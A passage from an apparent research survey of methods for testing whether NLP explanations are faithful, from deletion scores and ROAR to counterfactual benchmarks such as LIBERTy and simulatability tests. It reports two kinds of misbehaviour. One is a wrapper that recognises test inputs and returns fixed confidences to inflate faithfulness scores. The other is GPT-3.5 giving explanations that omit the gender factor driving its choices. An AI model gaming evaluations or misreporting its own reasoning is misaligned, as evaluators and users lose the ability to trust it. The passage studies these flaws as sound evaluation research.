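The clearest measurement of this effect comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% blanked out reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original fall came from showing the network a kind of picture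 it had not been trained on.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain more carefully why this is a problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They acknowledge that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in confidence. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. A researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with a "mask" marker that never appears in the training data. The model's output for the marker, and therefore the measured importance of every word in the dictionary, depends largely on the model's random starting weights and other settings.

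The method of removal also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways from sentence pairs and film-review sentences, and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was closer to the model's training data. Replacing words with the mask marker, or blocking the model's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Cutting words out, as ERASER does, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews by up to 4.72 points more. Replacing each removed word's internal vector with zeros reduced the accuracy of BERT, a similar model, by up to 10.45 points more than the mask marker did. Two papers can therefore report different "comprehensiveness" scores for the same model and highlights.

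### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a uniform value, trained networks from scratch and measured accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better method. They repeated this with up to 90% of the pixels replaced and trained five networks each time. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

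ROAR's retraining step corrects an error in plain removal, which can make a bad ranking of features look good. In a test with 16 made-up features, only four of which carried information, the researchers used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

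But retraining means testing a different model from the one being explained, and the new model can learn from whatever evidence is left. If a researcher deletes "movie" everywhere and retrains the earlier classifier, which responded only to that word, the new classifier will learn from "gorgeous" and "witty" instead. Accuracy will barely fall, so the highlight of "movie" will score poorly even though it is faithful to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an important feature, and recommend removing features at several levels to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. That might show which features are redundant in the data, but not which of them the original model used.

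The pattern of gaps can also reveal the label. If a method deletes the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, a retrained model can infer the label from the position of the gap. Accuracy then stays high, and the method looks poor whichever words it deleted. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a related fault in image tests. Processing importance maps without using the model or the data often improved their ROAR scores, even though it could not have added information about the model. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry maps. ROAR also needs a new set of models for every method under comparison and cannot score an individual explanation.

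### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues instead train the model on masked text from the start. Every training batch contains each text twice, once whole and once with a random 50 to 95% of its words masked, both with the correct label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. Because the model being explained is also the one tested on masked text, researchers can evaluate single explanations.

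Scores were often much worse after this training. For BoolQ, the best rationales found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with mask-trained ones. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get when masked texts are unfamiliar, because more deletions then push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. If so, part of what looks like faithfulness in ordinary models comes from their erratic behaviour on damaged text. The new scores describe the mask-trained model, so they are most useful if developers deploy that model. They show little about an existing system trained in the ordinary way.

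*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) needs less training than ROAR, but it tests a fine-tuned copy of the model instead of the original. It fine-tunes the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. The test then deletes a random part of the rationale, never more than that share of the whole input. For example, suppose the rationale has 30 words in a 100-word review, and the tester plans to delete half of it. If the copy was fine-tuned with at most 10% of words missing, the test deletes 10 words instead of 15. Because the gaps in fine-tuning are random, they can't reveal the label as they can in ROAR, and the same copy works for every attribution method.

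To test F-Fidelity, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, which gave a known order from best to worst. F-Fidelity's clearest success was with photographs. On one set, with signs adjusted so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one, plain removal scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60. The results on text give much less reason to prefer it. Plain removal already ranked the explanations almost perfectly on short film-review sentences with an older type of network. As with ROAR, the fine-tuned copy might also rely on different words from the original model, but it is probably closer to the original than a model trained from scratch because it starts from the same weights.

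### Masking words partly

Zhao and Aletras avoid retraining by damaging the input less. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their "soft" tests randomly set some of these numbers to zero, with the share depending on the token's importance score. If "gorgeous" scores 0.9, soft sufficiency keeps about 90% of its numbers and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 10%. The tests use every token, so nobody has to choose a rationale length.

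The researchers then checked how often each measure scored an attribution method's explanation higher than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of pairs, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so even the improved measures did poorly, although the formula counts ties as failures and some attribution methods may have been no better than random.

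The soft tests have their own bias. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.3, soft sufficiency keeps twice as much of the text for the first method, and that alone makes the method look better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by raising each method's scores to the power that gives them a chosen average. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.70. After this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models tested.

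Software toolkits such as *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) package these tests for general use. EvalxNLP computes eight attribution methods and scores them with four measures of faithfulness, three of agreement with human marks and two of complexity. In its demonstration on Movie Reviews, the faithfulness measures ranked different methods first. A simple gradient method, which scores each token by how strongly small changes to it would affect the output, did best on both soft tests, while LIME and a method called DeepLIFT each did best on one of the other two. The soft sufficiency result is uncertain because EvalxNLP treats lower values as better, whereas higher is better in Zhao and Aletras's formula. Users should check which version the code computes before choosing a method by this score.

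### Raising the score with the same explanations

If a model treats masked texts differently from ordinary ones, a developer can exploit the difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by building a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. For each classifier and attribution method, they trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale deleted. For the incomplete texts, it also identifies the label the classifier gave to the full text.

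The wrapper passes a full text to the original classifier, so the prediction and explanation stay the same. It returns a confidence of 1 in the original label if the input is only the rationale, and 0 if the rationale is missing. Suppose the classifier's confidence in a review's label is 0.7 on the full text and 0.4 after the rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.3 without the wrapper and 0.7 with it.

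The rationale was the top 10% of tokens. On Movie Reviews, the wrapper sharply raised comprehensiveness, but the classifier's F1 score for predicting labels stayed at 92.4 in every case.

| Highlights chosen by | Comprehensiveness, original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

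With the wrapper, random highlights scored far higher than LIME's highlights did without it. The published figures for random highlights are identical on Movie Reviews and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error, but the effect also appears on MultiRC, where random highlights rose from 0.10 to 0.75.

Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average for Movie Reviews. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on the rationales alone, which left little room for improvement. It was also 77.7% confident with the rationales deleted, which left a lot of room for comprehensiveness to rise. Hsia and colleagues reverse ERASER's sign for sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores. Adding the scores then cancels the confidence on the full text:

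comprehensiveness + sufficiency = confidence on the rationale alone − confidence without the rationale

The sum therefore cannot exceed 1. On Movie Reviews, its average across the four kinds of highlight rose from 0.14 to 0.78.

On real reviews, the two systems give the same answers and the same highlights, yet the wrapped model appears far more faithful. Its highlights arguably do control it, since deleting them sends its confidence to zero, but this happens only on texts that no user submits. Comprehensiveness is therefore unsuitable for a public ranking in which developers supply their own models, although the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything like the detector.

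Training on masked text does not remove every such loophole. Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly masked texts to predict the correct label. Its designers use it to judge whether a rationale contains real evidence or just encodes the answer, for example with a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues looked up the classifier's answer and then highlighted the words in the review most strongly associated with that label in the training data, regardless of how the classifier had reached its answer. With 10 such words per review, EVAL-X predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test.

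### Comparing a rationale with random words

*ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation; Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each rationale with random sets of words of the same size, without changing the model. Any damage caused by deleting most of a text also affects the random sets, so the comparison partly corrects for it. The method removes words in two ways, called "operators". Deletion cuts everything except the rationale. Infill replaces the other words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding those on a list of words that indicate a label.

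The first quantity to compute is the share of the model's confidence that the rationale preserves:

score retention = (confidence on the altered text − confidence on an empty text) / (confidence on the full text − confidence on an empty text)

If confidence never rises above its level on the full text, this is algebraically the same as the rescaled sufficiency that Carton and colleagues used on human rationales. ICE then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats. The p-value measures how easily a random choice could have done as well:

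p = (1 + random sets that score at least as high) / (1 + all random sets)

Basu and Chakraborty work through the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. The model's confidence is 0.78 on the full text, 0.50 on an empty text, and 0.72 after deletion, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
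| Confidence in "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Score retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |
| p-value, from the formula above | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The win rates look more impressive than the p-values. Even a 92% win rate gives a p-value of 5/51, or 0.098, which is just under the researchers' cut-off of 0.10 before they correct for testing many examples. A five-word text is also too short for this test. It contains only ten pairs of words, so about five of 50 random draws will be the same pair as the rationale, and the rationale can only tie with those.

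In the main experiments, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets: short and long film reviews, news topics and e-SNLI. They selected the top 20% of tokens by either attention or gradients. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful". Fourteen of these used gradients. On the example review, gradients from one Llama model selected "a" and none of the adjectives, for a win rate of 0%. ERASER's raw scores reveal such failures only if the researcher also scores random words. But nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%. The paper's confidence intervals for other results extend about two to five points either side, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random.

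Changing the operator could reverse the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill, the largest gap in the study. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, infill often gave the higher rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little normal text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as uncertainty. Adding more operators would not necessarily help. The mask marker that worked well with BERT gave attention a win rate of 12.9% on GPT-2, compared with 59.8% under deletion, because models of that type don't handle masks properly.

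The study also found almost no correlation on e-SNLI between a rationale's win rate and its overlap with the words people marked. With three models and both attribution methods, the correlation was always between −0.04 and 0.04. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so they could have missed a weaker one. The result may not apply to other tasks, especially as e-SNLI restricts which words annotators can mark.

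ICEBench, the benchmark released with the method, fixes the dataset versions so that others can repeat the tests, and testing one model on one dataset takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The main experiments cover only models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Testing attention and gradients also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. The verdicts depend on cut-offs that Basu and Chakraborty chose: below 50% is anti-faithful, 50 to 55% near-random, 55 to 60% weakly faithful and above 60% faithful. In their table, they label the 68% in the film example "weakly faithful", although it is faithful by these cut-offs. When the operator changed, 5 of 28 attention results crossed the 55% line, and a different line would give a different count.

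Random words are also a weak baseline. Most words in a review are weak evidence of whether the critic liked the film, so a method that picks almost any adjective will win most comparisons, even if it misses the words that mattered most. Hase and colleagues used a stronger baseline, trying many random sets and keeping the best one. Limited to about 1,000 model runs per explanation, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

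## Changing one concept in a text and comparing the effects

Deleting words leaves unnatural text and works poorly for a concept expressed across a whole review, such as how good the food was. Some benchmarks therefore use counterfactuals, which are versions of a text with one concept changed. The tester runs a model on the original and the counterfactual and measures how much the output changes. This difference is the reference answer for explanations that score the concept's importance.

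### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind. It started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews and covered four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which could be positive, negative or unknown. Crowd workers rewrote each review to meet a goal, such as making the food negative, as if only that part of the meal had been different. In a simplified example, changing the lobster from excellent to terrible in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" lowers the rating from four stars to two. The rewriting produced 15,089 texts in all. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and the majority label matched the goal for 99% of the edits.

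The reference answer is the individual causal concept effect:

effect = model's output on the counterfactual − model's output on the original

The model outputs a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of changes, one per rating. If making the lobster bad moves 0.6 of the probability from four stars to two, the effect is −0.6 for four stars, +0.6 for two and zero for the rest. Averaging these effects over many reviews gives the causal concept effect. For a version of BERT trained on these reviews, changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change in noise raised it by 0.75.

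An explanation method has to estimate the effect without seeing the counterfactual. Abraham and colleagues' baseline, called Approx, uses another real review with the right combination of concepts. In the lobster example, that could be any review with bad food, good ambiance, rude service and no mention of noise, even if it describes a different restaurant. They compared Approx with six published methods.

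Most of the six methods did no better than the baseline, Approx. On BERT, Approx had the smallest error for the size of the effect, 0.44 against 0.54 for the next best method, and nearly tied for first place on direction. Two well-known methods, TCAV and ConceptSHAP, were no better than random guesses at direction. S-Learner, which fits a simple regression from concept labels to the model's outputs, beat Approx on a distance that combines size and direction, scoring 0.74 against 0.81 (lower is better).

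The human edits are also an imperfect reference. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal. Most of these pairs had ratings within one star of each other, but one star is more than the average effect of noise.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to rewrite the original review instead of searching for a matching one. With three examples in the prompt, the average error over five models was 0.30, compared with 0.58 for Approx. This result favours language models as explainers, but the score might partly measure how well ChatGPT imitates a crowd worker, because both the reference and the estimate came from small edits to a short review.

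### Texts written from a causal model

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026 and published that July, avoids human editing by using a structural causal model. This model has a formula for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a random term, called noise, that stands for everything else. Arrows from causes to effects form the causal graph. Anyone who knows the formulas and the noise for one case can change a variable, keep the noise fixed and recompute everything that depends on that variable. The result, called a structural counterfactual, is the same case as it would have been with that one change.

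Nobody knows the formulas behind real reviews or CVs. Toker and colleagues therefore write the formulas first and generate the texts from them:

1. Define the concepts, the graph and a formula for each concept.
2. Draw the noise at random and compute every concept's value.
3. Draw a persona, made of a few facts about the writer, and a template, usually an outline taken from a real text.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, persona and template, with random word choice turned off.
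5. Change one concept, keep the noise and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
6. Have GPT-4o write the counterfactual with the same persona and template.

In the CV dataset, education depends on three demographic concepts, each coded as a whole number:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise, rounded to a level from 0 to 3

Suppose an applicant is a white woman aged 33 to 44, with codes 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.2. The formula gives 1.4, which rounds to level 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male gives 1.8, which rounds to level 2, a master's. Education also affects other concepts. If the applicant's work experience is at level 1 and the noise for certificates is 0.1, the higher degree raises the result of the certificates formula from 0.40 to 0.55, so the male applicant also has professional certificates. A crowd worker asked to change only the gender would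 probably have left both qualifications unchanged.

Random word choice is turned off, so without the persona and template, each combination of concepts would produce a single, rather generic text. Using the same persona and template for the original and the counterfactual also helps keep the story the same.

The three datasets use different kinds of text and graph.

| Dataset | Text | Model predicts | Concepts | Pairs |
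|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No, verbal or physical violence | Gender, age, race, years of nursing, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, such as fever and facial pain | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Race, gender, age, education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

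The texts average 311 to 351 words. Toker and colleagues adapted the violence graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota and based the other two graphs on medical knowledge and employment statistics. In the disease graph, the arrows run from the disease to its symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the true disease, although it may change a model's diagnosis.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

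One of LIBERTy's two scores for an explanation, error distance, measures how far the explanation's estimate is from the true effect. Both are vectors, and the score averages their straight-line distance, their difference in length and their cosine distance, which compares only direction. A perfect estimate scores 0.

Many explanation methods produce importance scores on their own scale, so error distance is meaningless for them. Order-faithfulness uses only the ranking. Gat and colleagues proposed its underlying condition, that a method should rank one concept change above another if and only if the first has the larger true effect. LIBERTy turns this into a score by checking whether the explanation orders pairs of concept changes correctly.

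Suppose two changes to a CV raise the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and 0.10. Explanation A scores them 6 and 2, on an arbitrary scale. Explanation B estimates the effects as 0.15 and 0.20.

| | First change | Second change | Average error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Explanation A | 6 | 2 | 2.53 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

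For A, the gaps are 5.7 and 1.9. With single positive numbers, the cosine distance is 0 and the other two distances both equal the gap, so the error is two-thirds of the average gap, or 2.53. B is much closer in size but puts the wrong change first, so A would be more useful for deciding which concept to investigate. LIBERTy's models output three probabilities, so the real calculation compares the order for each class separately, and an explanation that gets two classes right and one wrong scores 0.67. One weakness is that reversing the order of 0.30 and 0.29 lowers the score as much as reversing 0.30 and 0.10.

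Gat and colleagues also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data can fail if there is a hidden common cause. But the proof assumes that the approximations produce, on average, the same predictions as real interventions, which may not be true of a language model's edits.

### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained three smaller ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) on the generated texts and prompted the other two, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, without training them on the task. The table gives averages over all available models and datasets. The matching methods all search for existing texts with the new concept value and average the results over the three best matches.

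| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Matches texts using a DeBERTa model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Matches predicted probabilities for the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Matches predicted values of the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Matches general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
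| PT Match | Matches texts using DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's internal numbers | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's results cover only the disease data and the three trained models, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for an age or a race. ConceptSHAP, the eighth method, ranks concepts over a whole dataset instead of explaining single predictions. It ordered 33 to 45% of concept pairs correctly, which is worse than expected from a random ranking. FT Match ordered 78 to 88% correctly. For GPT-4o on CVs, the three most influential concepts were experience, education and race, but FT Match ranked age in the top three instead of race.

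FT Match has an advantage in explaining DeBERTa, one of the five models, because it relies on another DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels, and the two probably represent texts similarly. Its error was only 0.16 on DeBERTa but 0.48 on GPT-4o, slightly below the 0.52 for ConVecs. FT Match is still the best method overall, but its lead on a model unlike the matcher is much smaller than its average lead.

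The rewriting method that won on CEBaB came second to last in Toker and colleagues' tests. They argue that human annotators and language models agree on CEBaB because both make small edits to a text, whereas a structural counterfactual follows formulas that Gemini has to guess. The choice of prompt doesn't explain the result. They tried four prompts on CVs and used the one that named both the concepts to hold fixed and those that might change. Another prompt had a lower error, 0.54 instead of 0.57, but Approx had an average error of 0.40 for the same three models.

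One of the published examples suggests another reason for rewriting's poor results. The only changed concept is socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but GPT-4o wrote a whole new CV. The new applicant has led teams and increased client engagement, neither of which the original mentions. If a model's output differs between the two CVs, LIBERTy attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic status. Gemini would do badly on this pair if it changed only the sentence about the applicant's background, even though many people would consider that a cleaner test. Rewriting therefore does seem to predict LIBERTy's counterfactuals poorly, but this is weaker evidence that small edits give a wrong estimate of a model's response to the concept itself. Rewriting also did well in some cases, with the lowest error of any method (0.43) for GPT-4o on CVs.

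### How strongly models respond to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly a model reacts to a change in the concept. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in the model's three probabilities, then average these totals over many pairs. The result is 0 if the model never reacts and 2 if it always moves from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. The "true effect" is how much the concept changes the real label in the causal model.

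| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 (trained) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
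| CV: education | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.36 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models respond much less to demographic concepts, probably because developers train them further after their initial training to avoid bias. This is more striking because GPT-4o's instructions for CVs explicitly said to use both demographic and professional details.

But the evidence is weak. The study's only proprietary model, GPT-4o, is now old. Its response to race in the violence data is larger than the true effect, and its responses to two non-demographic concepts, a nurse's licence and years of experience, are as small as its response to age. Llama, whose weights are public, barely responds to anything in the violence data, so its low figures for race and gender need no separate explanation. Neither model had seen the training examples, so neither could have learned how strong each effect was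 in an invented world. Comparing one model before and after bias training would be a much better test.

The CV figures also don't measure discrimination directly. Race and gender affect an applicant's true quality only through education and what follows from it, so the counterfactual applicant may have a different degree. A model that ignored gender could still react to the changed degree. An employer checking for bias would want to know the direct effect of race or gender, with qualifications held constant. Toker and colleagues note that their graphs make it possible to separate direct from indirect effects, but the sensitivity scores combine them.

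### Whether an invented world is a fair test

All the texts in LIBERTy are synthetic. Toker and colleagues recruited 13 annotators, who rated fluency at 4.85 out of 5 and scored the pairs 4.44 for whether they could plausibly come from the same writer in a parallel world. The annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in CVs, the lowest share. If a CV never mentions the applicant's race, changing the race may alter little except incidental wording, and the measured effect then has little to do with race. Toker and colleagues argue that synthetic inputs are realistic in one respect, because models increasingly process text written by other models. That seems reasonable for cover letters, but less so for patients' forum posts.

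The graphs are also simplifications. The CV formula above treats race as a number from 0 to 3, so changing an applicant from Black to Asian adds 1.2 education levels before rounding. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because faithfulness is about the model being explained rather than the world.

This is a good answer to the charge that the graph is unrealistic, because the difference between a model's outputs on two texts is a fact about the model, however the texts were produced. But the graph also determines which two texts LIBERTy compares. Without the arrow from gender to education, the male applicant would have kept the bachelor's degree, and the "effect of gender" would have been different. Matching methods may also benefit because the texts they search come from the same formulas as the reference. Another graph could change the scores and perhaps the ranking of methods.

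For the same reason, the reference is exact only within the generator. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the process and the texts are artificial. The claim of exactness also depends on turning off random word choice. Otherwise, chance choices that nobody could record and repeat would make the two texts differ, often so much that they told different stories. As an alternative, Toker and colleagues suggest averaging over several counterfactuals, which would also reduce the effect of accidental changes, such as the applicant who suddenly led teams.

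A more basic limit is that somebody has to list the concepts beforehand. A list for film reviews might include acting, plot and humour but not the word "movie", so this kind of benchmark would miss the flawed classifier that responds only to that word. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only concept-based explanations, which they consider well suited to decision-makers, but such explanations are little help when nobody suspects what the model is using.

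### Letting a language model find the concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to list concepts and write the counterfactuals. The researchers compare each concept's measured effect with how often the explained model's self-explanations cite it. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred candidate B, the woman, in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred candidate A, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

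The size of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ. For this swap it is 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the citation rates across all concepts in a question, so a concept with a large effect and a citation rate of zero tends to lower the score.

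This method works on ordinary questions and needs no causal graph, but Matton and colleagues have to assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. That assumption suits a test for gender bias, where everything else should stay the same, but is less suited to symptoms, since sensitivity to light may cause a headache. The measured effects also depend on how well the second model changes only the intended concept, and LIBERTy's results cast doubt on models' ability to do this.

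In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also try to discover the graph. Their graph describes how a model gets from a text through concepts to an answer, rather than how the text came about. The model being explained proposes concepts that separate its predicted classes, labels each text with them, and then rewrites the texts in chains of up to 11 rounds. A rewrite counts only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two others change. An algorithm then infers the graph's arrows from the enlarged set of texts.

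Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried this on three models, partly with LIBERTy's disease posts. The models produced similar concepts for synthetic texts but different ones for natural texts, which suggests that a fixed list could suit one model better than another. No reference graph exists for this process, so the researchers could check only whether the graphs were stable and whether each concept's supposed causes predicted it well. The explained model also supplies the concepts, the labels and the rewrites. If it consistently misreports what it detects in a text, the graph could pass both checks and still be wrong.

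## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

Benchmarks built on causal concept effects can only score explanations that assign numbers to concepts on a given list. Simulation tests directly measure simulatability, which is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict the model's output with the help of an explanation. They can score any explanation the observer can read, including highlighted words and free text.

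### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's answer to that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees that answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the input.

Suppose the film-review classifier that responds only to "movie" has labelled "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. A good counterfactual replaces "movie" with "film". An observer who saw "movie" highlighted will expect the label to change, while one who saw the adjectives highlighted will not. Deleting "witty" would be a poor test, because both observers would correctly predict "positive".

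Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with people and designed them to limit guessing. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the new inputs, because those might have revealed the answers. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction stayed the same for half of the changed inputs, so a participant who always assumed "no change" would be right only half the time.

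### When the explanation gives away the answer

In other studies, the observer reads an explanation of the same input they are tested on. One question in a common-sense dataset is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices include "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can work out the model's answer from that sentence without learning how the model works.

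Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if a simulator (the model that plays the observer) can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Discarding them all would leave very little data, so the researchers adjust the score instead:

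1. Split the explanations into those that leak and those that don't.
2. In each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with the input and the explanation.
3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

| Group | Explanations | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Difference |
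|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +0.30 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 7 | 6 | −0.10 |

Without the adjustment, accuracy rises from 70% to 96%, a gain of 0.26. The adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

Equal weighting gives each item in the smaller group more influence on the score. One more correct prediction among the ten would raise the score by 0.05, but one among the ninety would raise it by less than 0.006. For the human explanations in e-SNLI, about 3% of the items would determine half the score. In the leaking group, the explanation reveals the answer, so a simulator that sees it will nearly always be right, and the difference mostly reflects how many answers the simulator could not predict from the input alone.

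### Follow-up questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this kind of leakage by asking about other inputs. In one example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gives the opposite answer.

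A language model writes up to ten such follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then decide whether the explanation, together with common sense, implies an answer to each question, and the researchers drop the questions where it doesn't. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the remaining questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions. One similarity measure divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33 and the generality of that pair is 0.67.

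Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it was not substantially higher for chains of thought than for explanations written after the answer. Chen and colleagues regard 80% as low, but the figure is hard to interpret because nobody tried to predict the same answers without the explanations. An observer who assumed that GPT-4 would answer correctly might have done about as well.

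### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Mayne and colleagues released in February 2026, adds the missing baseline. The observer makes each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without it. Both times it sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question.

- simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

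With Qwen 3 32B as the explained model, observers' accuracy was 71.18% without explanations and 81.44% with them. The gain is 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so the normalised gain is 35.6%. A value of 100% would mean that observers predicted everything correctly with explanations, and a negative value means that they did better without them.

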